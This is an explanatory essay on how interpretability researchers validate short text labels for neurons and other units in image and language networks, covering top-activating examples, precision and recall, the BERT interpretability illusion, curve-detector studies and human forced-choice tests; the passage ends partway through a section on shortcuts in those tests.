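# Are a few good examples enough? Validating descriptions of neurons in neural networks

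## What a neuron label claims and what is usually shown for it

A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic elements, called neurons. Training adjusts the network's settings until it performs a task well, but nobody decides in advance what each neuron will do. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out afterwards, often by giving each neuron a short description, such as "responds to dogs" or "responds to days of the week". Researchers use these descriptions to look for biases and for reliance on irrelevant cues such as watermarks, and sometimes to choose which neurons to delete, so a wrong description can mislead them.

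The general word for such an element is *unit*, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses for any part of a network that gives a single number for each input. A neuron is the simplest case. A unit can also be a channel of a convolutional network, a common design for image tasks. A channel applies one small pattern detector at every position of an image, which produces a grid of numbers, and researchers reduce the grid to one number, for instance by averaging it. A unit may also be a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active parts out of a large set.

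A unit's *activation* is the number it gives for one input, which may be a whole image or, in a language model, a token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. To find a unit's *top-activating examples*, a researcher runs the network on a collection of inputs, the *probing dataset*, and keeps the few with the highest activations. Any dataset yields top examples, even if it contains nothing the unit detects. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, looked at two neurons whose function they already knew, because each was a network's output for one class of bird, the little blue heron or the great white heron. On a dataset without any birds, the images that activated these neurons most showed dolphins and dinosaurs.

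### How researchers make labels

A *label* is a short text that says what a unit responds to. People can write labels by hand. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), paid online workers labelled units in a network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and offices. The workers looked at the 60 image segments that activated a unit most, named the common theme, and marked the segments that did not fit it.

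*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labeling of units. It compared the regions where a unit was most active with Broden, an image collection in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. It then labeled the unit with the concept that overlapped best, so a concept missing from Broden could not become a label. MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes free text instead. It uses a captioning model trained on human descriptions of about 20,000 units to describe what the 15 images that most activate a new unit have in common.

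CLIP-Dissect needs no human descriptions of units. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to score every probing image against 20,000 common English words, and it picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. For language models, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of the older GPT-2. According to the outline of the procedure in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the explaining model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activations and writes a short account of what the neuron fires on.

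Newer methods include *LINE* (2026), for vision models, and *NeuronScope* (2026). *NeuronScope* uses several language-model agents to describe polysemantic neurons, which respond to two or more unrelated concepts.

Most of these methods start from the images that activate the neuron most strongly. MILAN uses 15 images, and even CLIP-Dissect, which computes activations for the whole probing dataset, gives weight only to the top 100 images in the version that Oikarinen and Weng recommend. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* acknowledges that the top-activating image regions do not completely characterize what a neuron does in the network, but justifies using them on the grounds that earlier work had drawn useful results from them. That is a fair reason to generate labels this way, but using the same images as evidence for the label is a problem, because the method chose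 the label to fit them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise testing a label on data separate from the data that produced it.

### The usual evidence

Readers mostly see neuron labels in figures. The first figure in Bau and colleagues shows three units from three networks, one for table lamps, one for bicycle wheels and one for people, each with a few matching pictures. The first figure in *CLIP-Dissect* shows randomly chosen neurons with their top five images and the labels from competing methods. *CLIP-Dissect* colours each label green if it matched the five images, yellow if it matched but was too generic and red if it did not match, and states that these judgements were subjective. *LINE*, a recent paper, also shows each neuron with its top four images and the candidate labels. The equivalent for a language model is a few sentences with the activating tokens highlighted.

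Some papers add a rating study, in which people other than the authors see a unit's top examples and judge whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this perhaps the most common way of evaluating labels. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 image patches per unit and asked for a yes or no answer. Oikarinen and Weng showed raters ten images and, in the larger of two studies, used a five-point scale. Using outside raters removes some of the authors' bias, but the raters still see only the top examples.

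The number of examples also affects whether a neuron appears to have a single meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a model that reads both images and text to judge this for each neuron from its top 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 images. The share of neurons that passed fell as the number of images rose, and began to level off at about 20 images, far more than a figure with four or five per neuron provides.

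### From a unit to inputs, and from a text to units

In all of these figures, someone picks a unit, retrieves its top examples and reads off a theme. The search can also start from text: a user types in a concept and gets back the units that match it best. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticLens, a tool that supports both kinds of search.

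The tool first collects the top examples of every neuron (30 were enough in the authors' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs) and crops them to the part that drove the activation. A CLIP-like model turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. The same model turns the user's text into a vector in the same space. The search then returns the neuron *k* with the largest value of

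s(query, *k*) − s(empty text, *k*),

where s is cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way. The subtraction removes whatever similarity the neuron has to text in general.

Dreyer and colleagues ran such searches on ResNet50v2, an image classifier. The query "watermark" led to neurons whose top images carried watermarks or other overlaid text, and "bioluminescence" also found a match. But a query can be a poor description of the neuron that best matches it. The query "person" returned two neurons with narrower themes, which Dreyer and colleagues describe as "hijab" and "dark skin". Those may well be the neurons nearest to "person" in the network, but "person" would still be a poor label for either, because most pictures of people presumably do little to activate a hijab neuron.

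A search of this kind also always returns a best match from a large pool of neurons, even if the network never learned the concept, and that neuron's images may look passable to someone who expects to see the concept in them. Dreyer and colleagues guard against this by giving a neuron a label only if it is closer to the label than to the empty text. They found that the classifier had no neuron for Angus or Hereford, two breeds of cattle. However, each neuron's vector is an average over its top examples alone, so even a match that passes this test gives no information about how the neuron behaves on the rest of the dataset.

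### Four claims behind one figure

Suppose a paper shows one unit from a middle layer with five photographs of dogs, under the label "dog". Readers, and sometimes authors, take such a figure to support any of the following:

1. The unit's top-activating examples share a theme, and the label names it.
2. The label predicts the unit's activation over all inputs.
3. Most units in the layer are like this one.
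4. The network uses the concept to produce its output.

The photographs are direct evidence of a shared theme, and may be enough to establish it for those five images. Everything else in the list needs an additional assumption. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns about three of these assumptions: that a visualization represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that its behaviour represents the network's. The paper adds that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intentional or not.

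Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, read a label as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that fit it. This standard is demanding because a label fails if the neuron stays inactive on an input that fits or activates on one that does not. For example, one GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". A figure showing only the sentences that activated the neuron most would have left out the Thursday sentence.

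The five images in a figure also don't represent the next five hundred. Oikarinen and Weng took the neurons that looked most interpretable in two image networks and drew images at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well. In the top 1% and 5%, many images showed things only slightly related to the label, although labels for simple concepts such as colours fitted better. They suspect this is partly because the dataset doesn't have many images of each higher-level concept.

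How well the unit in a figure represents its layer depends on how it was chosen. *CLIP-Dissect* contains figures of random neurons and figures of the "most interpretable" ones, which look much better because they were selected for it. To get a fairer estimate, Oikarinen and Weng drew 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks and had two evaluators judge each label against ten top images, scoring a match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a mismatch as 0. The average was 0.655, with layers ranging from 0.41 to 0.815. This is good evidence of how label quality varies across a layer, but it only covers whether labels fit top images. The spread was far wider in GPT-2. OpenAI, announcing the work of Bills and colleagues, reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations for the 307,200 neurons scored poorly and that over 1,000 reached at least 0.8, on a score that compares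 predicted with true activations. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, which is still enough to fill a long and persuasive figure.

Whether and how the network uses the concept is a separate question. Later layers may not use the information a unit carries, or may use it for a purpose the label does not suggest. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could advance a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be correct in both cases, so a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output to tell them apart.

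### Recall and precision on one example

A label can fit every top example and still predict activation poorly. Suppose a probing dataset has 50,000 images, 5,000 of which contain a dog. A unit labeled "dog" is active on 500 images, where "active" means that its activation exceeds a cutoff set to admit the top 1%. All 500 images contain a dog, but they make up only 10% of the dog images in the dataset.

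| | Contains a dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Unit inactive | 4,500 | 45,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

The label's *recall* is the share of active images that contain the concept, which is here 500 / 500 = 1. Its *precision* is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit, which is here 500 / 5,000 = 0.1, so nine in ten dog pictures don't activate it.

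A spot-check draws its images from the first row of the table, so whether it shows five of them or all 500, every one will be a dog. The 4,500 inactive dog pictures are in the second row and won't appear in any list of top examples. The unit may respond only to spaniels, or to dogs on grass. Oikarinen and colleagues call such a label too generic, and point out that rating the top examples measures only recall. The label "dog" is still informative, since a dog picture is ten times as likely to activate the unit as a picture drawn at random (10% against 1%). But using it to predict that the unit will be active on a given dog picture would be wrong nine times out of ten.

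Papers disagree about which number to call precision and which to call recall. The definitions above follow Huang and colleagues in treating the label as the predictor and the unit's activation as the truth. Other researchers treat the unit as a classifier that tries to detect the concept, so the concept's presence is the truth and the two names are swapped. Zhou and colleagues, for example, defined a unit's "precision" as the percentage of its 60 top images that fitted the workers' theme, and found it above 75% for around 60% of the units in each layer. That figure is a recall in the terms used here. Under their naming, the dog unit would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Readers can tell which number a paper reports from its denominator, since recall as defined here divides by the number of inputs that activate the unit, and precision by the number that contain the concept.

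## What a few matching examples can establish

In a *spot-check*, a researcher judges a label by eye from a few examples, usually top-activating ones. The dog unit above passes a spot-check perfectly, even though its precision is 0.1. Spot-checks can still suggest a hypothesis, show that a certain kind of unit exists, or refute a label. They cannot establish a rate, such as the share of a layer's labels that are accurate.

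### Hypotheses, existence and refutation

Researchers can't test a unit against every possible concept, so five photographs of dogs are a good place to start. Researchers can use them to choose what to test next, such as other breeds, wolves, cats, and grass without a dog on it. It doesn't matter much how loosely they arrive at a hypothesis, as long as they then test it on new data.

One example is also enough to prove that something exists. If a unit's top images in a dataset all contain dogs, then there is at least one unit whose top images share that theme, though they don't show how it behaves on other inputs. How interesting this is depends on whether anyone doubted that such units exist. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper on how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, lists interpretable neurons, alongside many polysemantic ones, among the observed facts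 that a theory has to explain.

A few examples can refute a label just as quickly. If the label has to hold without exception, one clear counterexample is enough, as "Thursday" was for "days of the week". Most people who use labels tolerate some exceptions, and then a single counterexample proves little. But a label that fits none of a unit's top examples wrongly describes the unit's strongest activations, however loosely one reads it.

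A failed spot-check refutes the label but does not show that the neuron is meaningless. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. At least some neurons that researchers had dismissed as uninterpretable turned out to contribute to interpretable features.

### Why a handful of units gives no rate

Suppose a paper shows five units from a layer of 1,000, each with a label that fits its top images, and a reader wants to know what share of the layer would pass the same check. If the authors picked the five because they looked good, the examples prove only that the share is at least 0.5%. Even if the true share were only 3%, the authors would have had 30 good units to choose from.

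Suppose the authors instead drew five units at random, before looking at any of them, and all five passed. If *p* is the true share of units that would pass, the probability of five passes in a row is *p*⁵, which is about 5% at *p* = 0.55 and smaller for any lower *p*. The 95% one-sided lower bound on *p* is therefore about 55%. This result is decent evidence that more than half of the layer's units would pass, but it is compatible with four in ten failing.

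If all *n* units pass, the lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, which rises slowly as *n* grows. When some units fail, a two-sided interval is more natural. The interval in the last row below comes from Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions.

| Units drawn at random | Passes | Share of the layer that would pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | 10 | at least 74% |
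| 29 | 29 | at least 90% |
| 59 | 59 | at least 95% |
| 100 | 62 | roughly 52 to 71% |

A paper that reports 62 passes out of 100 randomly chosen units is much more informative than one that shows five perfect examples, even though it looks less impressive. The size of the layer hardly affects these numbers unless the sample includes a large part of the layer.

The arithmetic works only if researchers report every unit they drew. Suppose they draw 50 at random and print the best five. Even if only 20% of the layer would pass, they will find at least five passes about 98% of the time, so drawing at random gains them nothing. Replacing an awkward unit with a "more typical" one causes the same problem on a smaller scale. The result also applies only to the layers the units came from. Printing more pictures per unit doesn't improve the estimate of the pass rate, because fifty photographs for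 one dog unit are still evidence about only one unit.

A random sample of units, however large, only measures how often labels pass the check the researchers used. If they compared each label with the unit's top images, then 62% is the share of labels that match those images, and the dog unit's label counts as a pass.

### Neuron 221

A unit can pass the check on one dataset and get a completely different label on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) documented this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of Google's language model BERT. They gave BERT whole sentences and, for each one, kept the final-layer vector at a marker that BERT places at the start of its input. Researchers commonly use this vector as a summary of the sentence. It has 768 numbers, and they treat each as a neuron.

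Of 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". When the team ran the same model on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as the football club Everton entering talks about a new stadium. In 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones had characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these collections could have written a confident label, and either of the others would have shown it was wrong.

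To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection, a random sample of Wikipedia, and prepared three kinds of ten-sentence sets: the top ten sentences for a randomly selected neuron, the top ten for a random direction (with random weights on all 768 neurons), and, as a baseline, ten sentences drawn at random. Two of six annotators looked at each set and noted any property, whether of topic, wording or form, that at least three of the sentences shared. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

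| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) | 6.8 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) | 5.1 |

Overall, more than 80% of the top-activating sets had a pattern, compared with 14% of the random sets, so the themes people see in top examples are mostly real. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and about as strong, even though nobody designed or trained the network to use those directions. A theme in a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, since almost any direction in this space would have produced one.

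The samples are small enough that a moderate difference between neurons and random directions could have gone unnoticed. The Wilson confidence intervals are roughly 61 to 91% for neurons and 66 to 91% for random directions. The interval for random sentences is 5 to 31%, and that gap is much too large to be due to sampling error.

If we count each annotator's verdict separately, including those in the column of disagreements, annotators reported a pattern in 19 of 58 judgments of random sentences, or about a third. An author who inspects ten sentences alone, with no random sets mixed in, should expect to find a pattern fairly often even when none exists.

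The patterns also changed from one collection of data to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, counting notes that meant the same thing as one pattern. The per-collection counts add up to 25, 33 and 29, which suggests that each "neuron" in the table is one neuron on one collection. The average of 2.5 may therefore come from fairly few neurons. It is good evidence that neuron 221 was not an isolated case, but weak evidence of the exact size of the effect.

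### Where the illusion comes from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each dataset covers its own narrow range of English, and BERT places sentences from different datasets in different regions of its vector space. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using its vector, with high accuracy for most datasets. As a result, the sentences furthest along a given direction in one region have little to do with those furthest along it in another.

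This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The paper attributes their existence to local semantic coherence, meaning that BERT puts sentences with similar meanings close together. If one sentence about census data lies far out in some direction, its neighbours probably do too, and the top ten sentences will make that direction look like a census detector. To test this, the team compared how close the top sentences were to each other with how close they were to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two distributions overlapped more for sets in which annotators had found a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for sets without one (0.010), and the difference was statistically significant. This supports local clustering as a cause, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the patterns come primarily from local geometry, because a difference between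 two groups doesn't show how much of the effect clustering accounts for.

The remaining source is annotator error. Some annotators recorded about 0.5 patterns per direction they examined, and one recorded 1.6.

The illusion persisted after the team removed the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others, and even after it removed the furthest 10%, so a few strange sentences did not cause all of it. In the Quora data, though, the furthest 1% filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 lists. It is still worth checking whether the same few inputs appear at the top of many units' lists, because their shared theme then reflects the dataset more than any one unit.

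Some of BERT's neurons do have a meaning that holds across different collections of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In single collections it did so for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would produce almost none. Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that top examples are a poor way to find a neuron's stable meaning, because a sentence involves many concepts and a reader may notice a different one.

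### What earlier and later work adds

The result about random directions had a precedent. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the top images of single units with those of random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), using a network that recognized handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early image classifier. Both sets of images looked meaningful, so they concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual units. But their evidence was itself a spot-check of a few rows of pictures, with no count of how many directions looked meaningful. Eight years later, the BERT study added counts and a baseline of random sentences.

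Neither result shows that neurons are never special. In many layers the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, for example one that replaces negative values with zero. This treats neurons differently from other directions, and *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) formalizes the argument that this is why some neurons are interpretable at all. The 768 numbers in BERT's sentence vector are not the direct output of such a function, so there was less reason to expect meaningful neurons where the BERT study looked. Its authors checked two earlier layers only informally, and they believe the illusion occurs there as well.

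The dependence on the dataset also has clear support outside BERT. In image networks where the researchers knew the right answer, heron neurons had dolphins among their top images. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) accepts the finding and concludes from it that no pattern from a single dataset reflects what a neuron encodes. That seems a little too strong, because Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions that had a consistent meaning only within one collection, and a label for such a direction would be correct if it named the collection.

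Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their work on the language models GPT-2 and Pythia may avoid the illusion. First, they study "next-token neurons", whose outgoing connections promote one particular word, so there is independent evidence of what each neuron does. Second, they draw their examples from The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. Each of the 50 sets of top examples they tabulate came from more than one part of the mixture, and most came from three to five parts. Both reasons are sensible, and other researchers could easily use a mixed dataset too. But Neo and colleagues did not test their argument by repeating the BERT experiment on their neurons. They acknowledge that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, and that they looked only at the top of each neuron's range.

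### Below the top of the range

Looking only at a neuron's highest activations would be harmless if its lower activations hardly affected the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each neuron (in fact, each channel) of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on the ImageNet validation images. Loss is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. A neuron's effect on an image is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total.

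They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total effect came from the top of the ranking:

TI(β) = (sum of |effect| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |effect| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The table shows the averages over neurons.

| Images, ranked by activation | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
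|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The first two rows correspond to the images that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect rely on. An image in the top 15 has about nine times the average effect, but there are so few of these images that together they account for about a quarter of one percent of the total. Even the top tenth of all images accounts for less than a third. However, the formula adds up absolute changes, so many weak effects can outweigh a few strong ones. Someone who cares about the few images on which a neuron determines the answer might reasonably give the top images more weight than their share of the total.

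The shares alone don't make a label wrong. If weaker activations only meant a less obvious dog, "dog" would still be a good label for the whole range, but the content can also change as activations weaken. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range of some example neurons into eight equal steps and plotted which classes of image fell into each. Neuron 140, from the last block, responded to birds nearly throughout, though to different kinds at different levels. Neuron 136 responded to snow scenes such as skiing and snowmobiles at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down, so labels written from its top images mention only the snow.

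Neurons 136 and 140 are chosen examples, so they prove that both kinds exist but not how common each is. There is broader evidence that labels based on a neuron's highest activations do badly at lower ones. For every neuron in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng used a model that matches images with text to predict the neuron's activations from its label. They tested the predictions on about 10,000 images not used in the labelling. The average correlation with the true activations was only 0.09 for MILAN's labels and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's. Labels that combined several concepts with different weights, fitted to the whole range of activations, reached 0.38, though part of that improvement presumably came from the extra concepts rather than from using the whole range.

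### The case against relying on intuition

Leavitt and Morcos see trusting a few examples as part of a wider problem, which is that an evocative picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people project their own thoughts onto inkblots. They also note that researchers make many small choices when inspecting a network (which units, which images, which crop), and that these can push a result towards what they expected. They advise being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

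They support this with cases in which intuition failed. One concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Several popular methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The maps had looked right because they traced the edges of objects, which people also find important. Another is a thought experiment about a neuron that responds to random noise. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input might return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that excites it.

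They consider existence proofs weak evidence. Showing that a selective neuron exists is technically a test that could have failed, but it rarely shows whether the neuron matters to the network. They demonstrate better tests by improving one hypothesis in steps. The first version, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to test. The second, "If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons", is testable but gives no baseline for how many to expect by chance. A stronger version predicts that deleting selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest predicts that deleting neurons selective for, say, curves will lower accuracy on images with round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival prediction, that removing a curve direction spread over many neurons will do more damage.

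Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential for building understanding, but they object to stopping at intuition. For single examples, they recommend reporting where each one falls in the full distribution of activations. The dog figure would be much less misleading if its caption said that the five images came from the top 0.01%.

### The defence of close study

The best reply to this criticism is a very detailed study of very few neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that individual neurons deserve the kind of attention that biologists give to cells. Their main example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that appear to detect curves, each at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a longer 2020 article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, is devoted to ten of these neurons in a single layer.

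The article begins by separating claims that a spot-check would not distinguish. It is easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the image contains a curve. The article also claims that the curve itself causes the firing, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no meaningful second function; and that together they cover all orientations. Any of these further claims could be false even if the images that activate the neurons most strongly all contained curves.

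Many of the top images for 3b:379, the neuron the researchers studied most, are clocks, so a quick look would support "clock" about as well as "curve". To tell which description was right, they traced which earlier neurons had driven the response and found that these were responding to the curves in the picture. They also drew curves without clocks, and some of these raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Straight lines and sharp angles had much weaker effects. When they rotated natural images, one neuron in the family gradually stopped firing as the next one began.

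Cammarata also sampled over 800 images across all levels of activation and sorted them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. He did not see the activations while he sorted. Strong activations went with clear curves, weaker ones with curves that were too flat or slightly off angle, and strongly negative values (before the network cuts them off at zero) with curves at the wrong orientation. Here, unlike in neuron 136, a weaker activation seems to mean a poorer example of the same thing.

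Other evidence comes from the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. Olah and colleagues report that one can read a curve-detecting procedure directly from the weights, and that later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve neurons as one would expect. *Curve Circuits* (2021), a follow-up, tested that reading by building curve neurons by hand. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations in about the same way as the learned ones, which would be unlikely if the account of the neurons were badly wrong.

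The authors also acknowledge that neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and that most of the images Cammarata's labels would count as curves fall where it fires weakly or not at all. They therefore expected errors in the hand labels to dominate what they call recall (precision, as defined above), and did not publish a precision-recall curve. Instead they weighted each level of activation by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55%. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and tracing the response did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many images. That explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing which images the neuron responded to, so fresh labels from someone else would make it more convincing. Olah and colleagues accept that their evidence doesn't exclude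 a rare second function.

So the work gives very good reason to believe that curve detectors exist. Many researchers doubted this at the time, and Leavitt and Morcos allow that an existence proof carries weight in that situation. But the work doesn't show what share of units is understandable. Olah and colleagues make a claim about that share when they say that thousands of hours of study have led them to believe that the typical neuron, or at least the typical direction, is understandable. The article supports this claim with experience and chosen examples, and one of those examples, a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, counts against it.

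*Curve Detectors* also defends the spot-check. Studying the ten neurons took months, but the paper says that its authors had understood the basics "at our first glance", and that one can usually grasp a neuron family's main function that way. This may be true of curves. But it took those months of study to confirm that the first glance was correct, and nobody has done the same for a random sample of first glances.

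Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* for looking before measuring, because interpretability is a young field and its researchers do not yet know which quantities are worth measuring. Even a precise number can fail to track the property they care about. On Olah and Jermyn's own team, summary statistics made a new way of training sparse autoencoders look promising until someone inspected the features. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing spot-checks with a single score.

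Olah and Jermyn concede that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, and propose a test for when to trust it. An observation is trustworthy if it has so much structure that it can't be noise, and if that structure could only have come from the object under study. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass, and would pass even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. Olah and Jermyn say that structure alone isn't enough for some saliency maps to pass, because it may come from the original photograph.

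A row of top-activating examples fails for a similar reason. The examples can share a theme because of the dataset or because of the way the network groups similar inputs. In BERT, random directions produced such themes as readily as neurons did. Olah and Jermyn use the weights between curve detectors as one of their examples. These weights are stronger evidence because a picture of them contains no photograph or sentence whose structure a reader could mistake for the network's.

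## Measuring whether a unit is coherent without naming a concept

Suppose a researcher scores the label "dog" by how well it predicts a unit's activation, and the score is low. The unit may respond to so many unrelated things that no short label could predict its activation, or it may respond consistently to one thing that the label fails to name, such as wet fur. Looking for a better label is worthwhile only in the second case, but the researcher can't tell from the score which case it is.

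Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that, besides the unit itself, a label's score depends on how many examples the labelling model saw, how the prompt marked the activating words and what format the label took. They also doubt that the meaning of every understandable unit fits into a short phrase, so they count a unit as interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't.

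Researchers can test a unit's *semantic coherence* without labeling the unit. A unit is semantically coherent if the inputs that activate it share one meaning across its whole range of activation, not only at the top. If a unit passes the test but its label still scores badly, the problem is probably the label. If the unit fails, rewriting the label is unlikely to help much.

### The forced-choice test

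Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict the activations of channels in the middle layers of InceptionV1. Each trial went as follows:

1. The researchers ranked ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated the channel.
2. A participant saw nine photographs from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other.
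3. Two new photographs appeared between them, again one from the top and one from the bottom.
4. The participant picked the one that they thought also activated the channel strongly.

Participants were right 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without reference images, their accuracy fell to close to 50%. They scored 82% when the references were synthetic images, which a program generates to activate the channel as much as possible.

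Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with ones that looked especially interpretable, and found only a small, non-significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about hand-picked figures, but the comparison involved ten people, and their scores were near the maximum. The researchers also designed the task to get the best possible performance, taking the new images from the extremes of the ranking. They say they were often surprised that participants had found the right image.

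In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the test on 767 randomly chosen units from nine image models, with more than 1,900 online workers. The workers were right about 80% of the time with natural images, and none of the newer models did better than InceptionV1.

Recognising a theme is easier than knowing which part of the image matters. If a unit's top images all show dogs, the unit may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a square in each, one where covering the image reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the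 unit more. They scored about 67% with nine reference images and 60% with none, so the references added only about seven points. The two lead authors also took the test and scored 73% with natural reference images and 62% with none.

### When the images are not extreme

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also made the original task harder for two of their models. They kept the same extreme reference images but drew the new images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy with extreme images were not reliably easy with less extreme ones.

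This would be an unfair test if the extreme images formed a separate peak in the distribution of activations, because they might then reflect a different behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expected the less extreme images to show similar behaviour. But the content could still shift gradually along a single peak, as neuron 136 of ResNet-50 shifted from snow scenes to dog-like animals. The drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the units are less coherent than they looked, or that the same content is harder to see in weaker examples. Either way, a high score on extreme images is poor evidence about the rest of the range.

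### Right answers by elimination

People can also pass a forced-choice trial without understanding the unit. If all the low-activation references show monkeys and one of the new images is a monkey, they can infer that the other image is the answer. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) identified this shortcut, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), by four of the same authors, measured its size. The experiment replaced the top reference images with images from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it stayed above that, by different amounts for two networks.

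| Test | Accuracy with natural references | Accuracy with no or uninformative references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, extreme images | 92% | close to 50% | about 42 points |
| InceptionV1, covered squares | 67% | 60% | 7 points |
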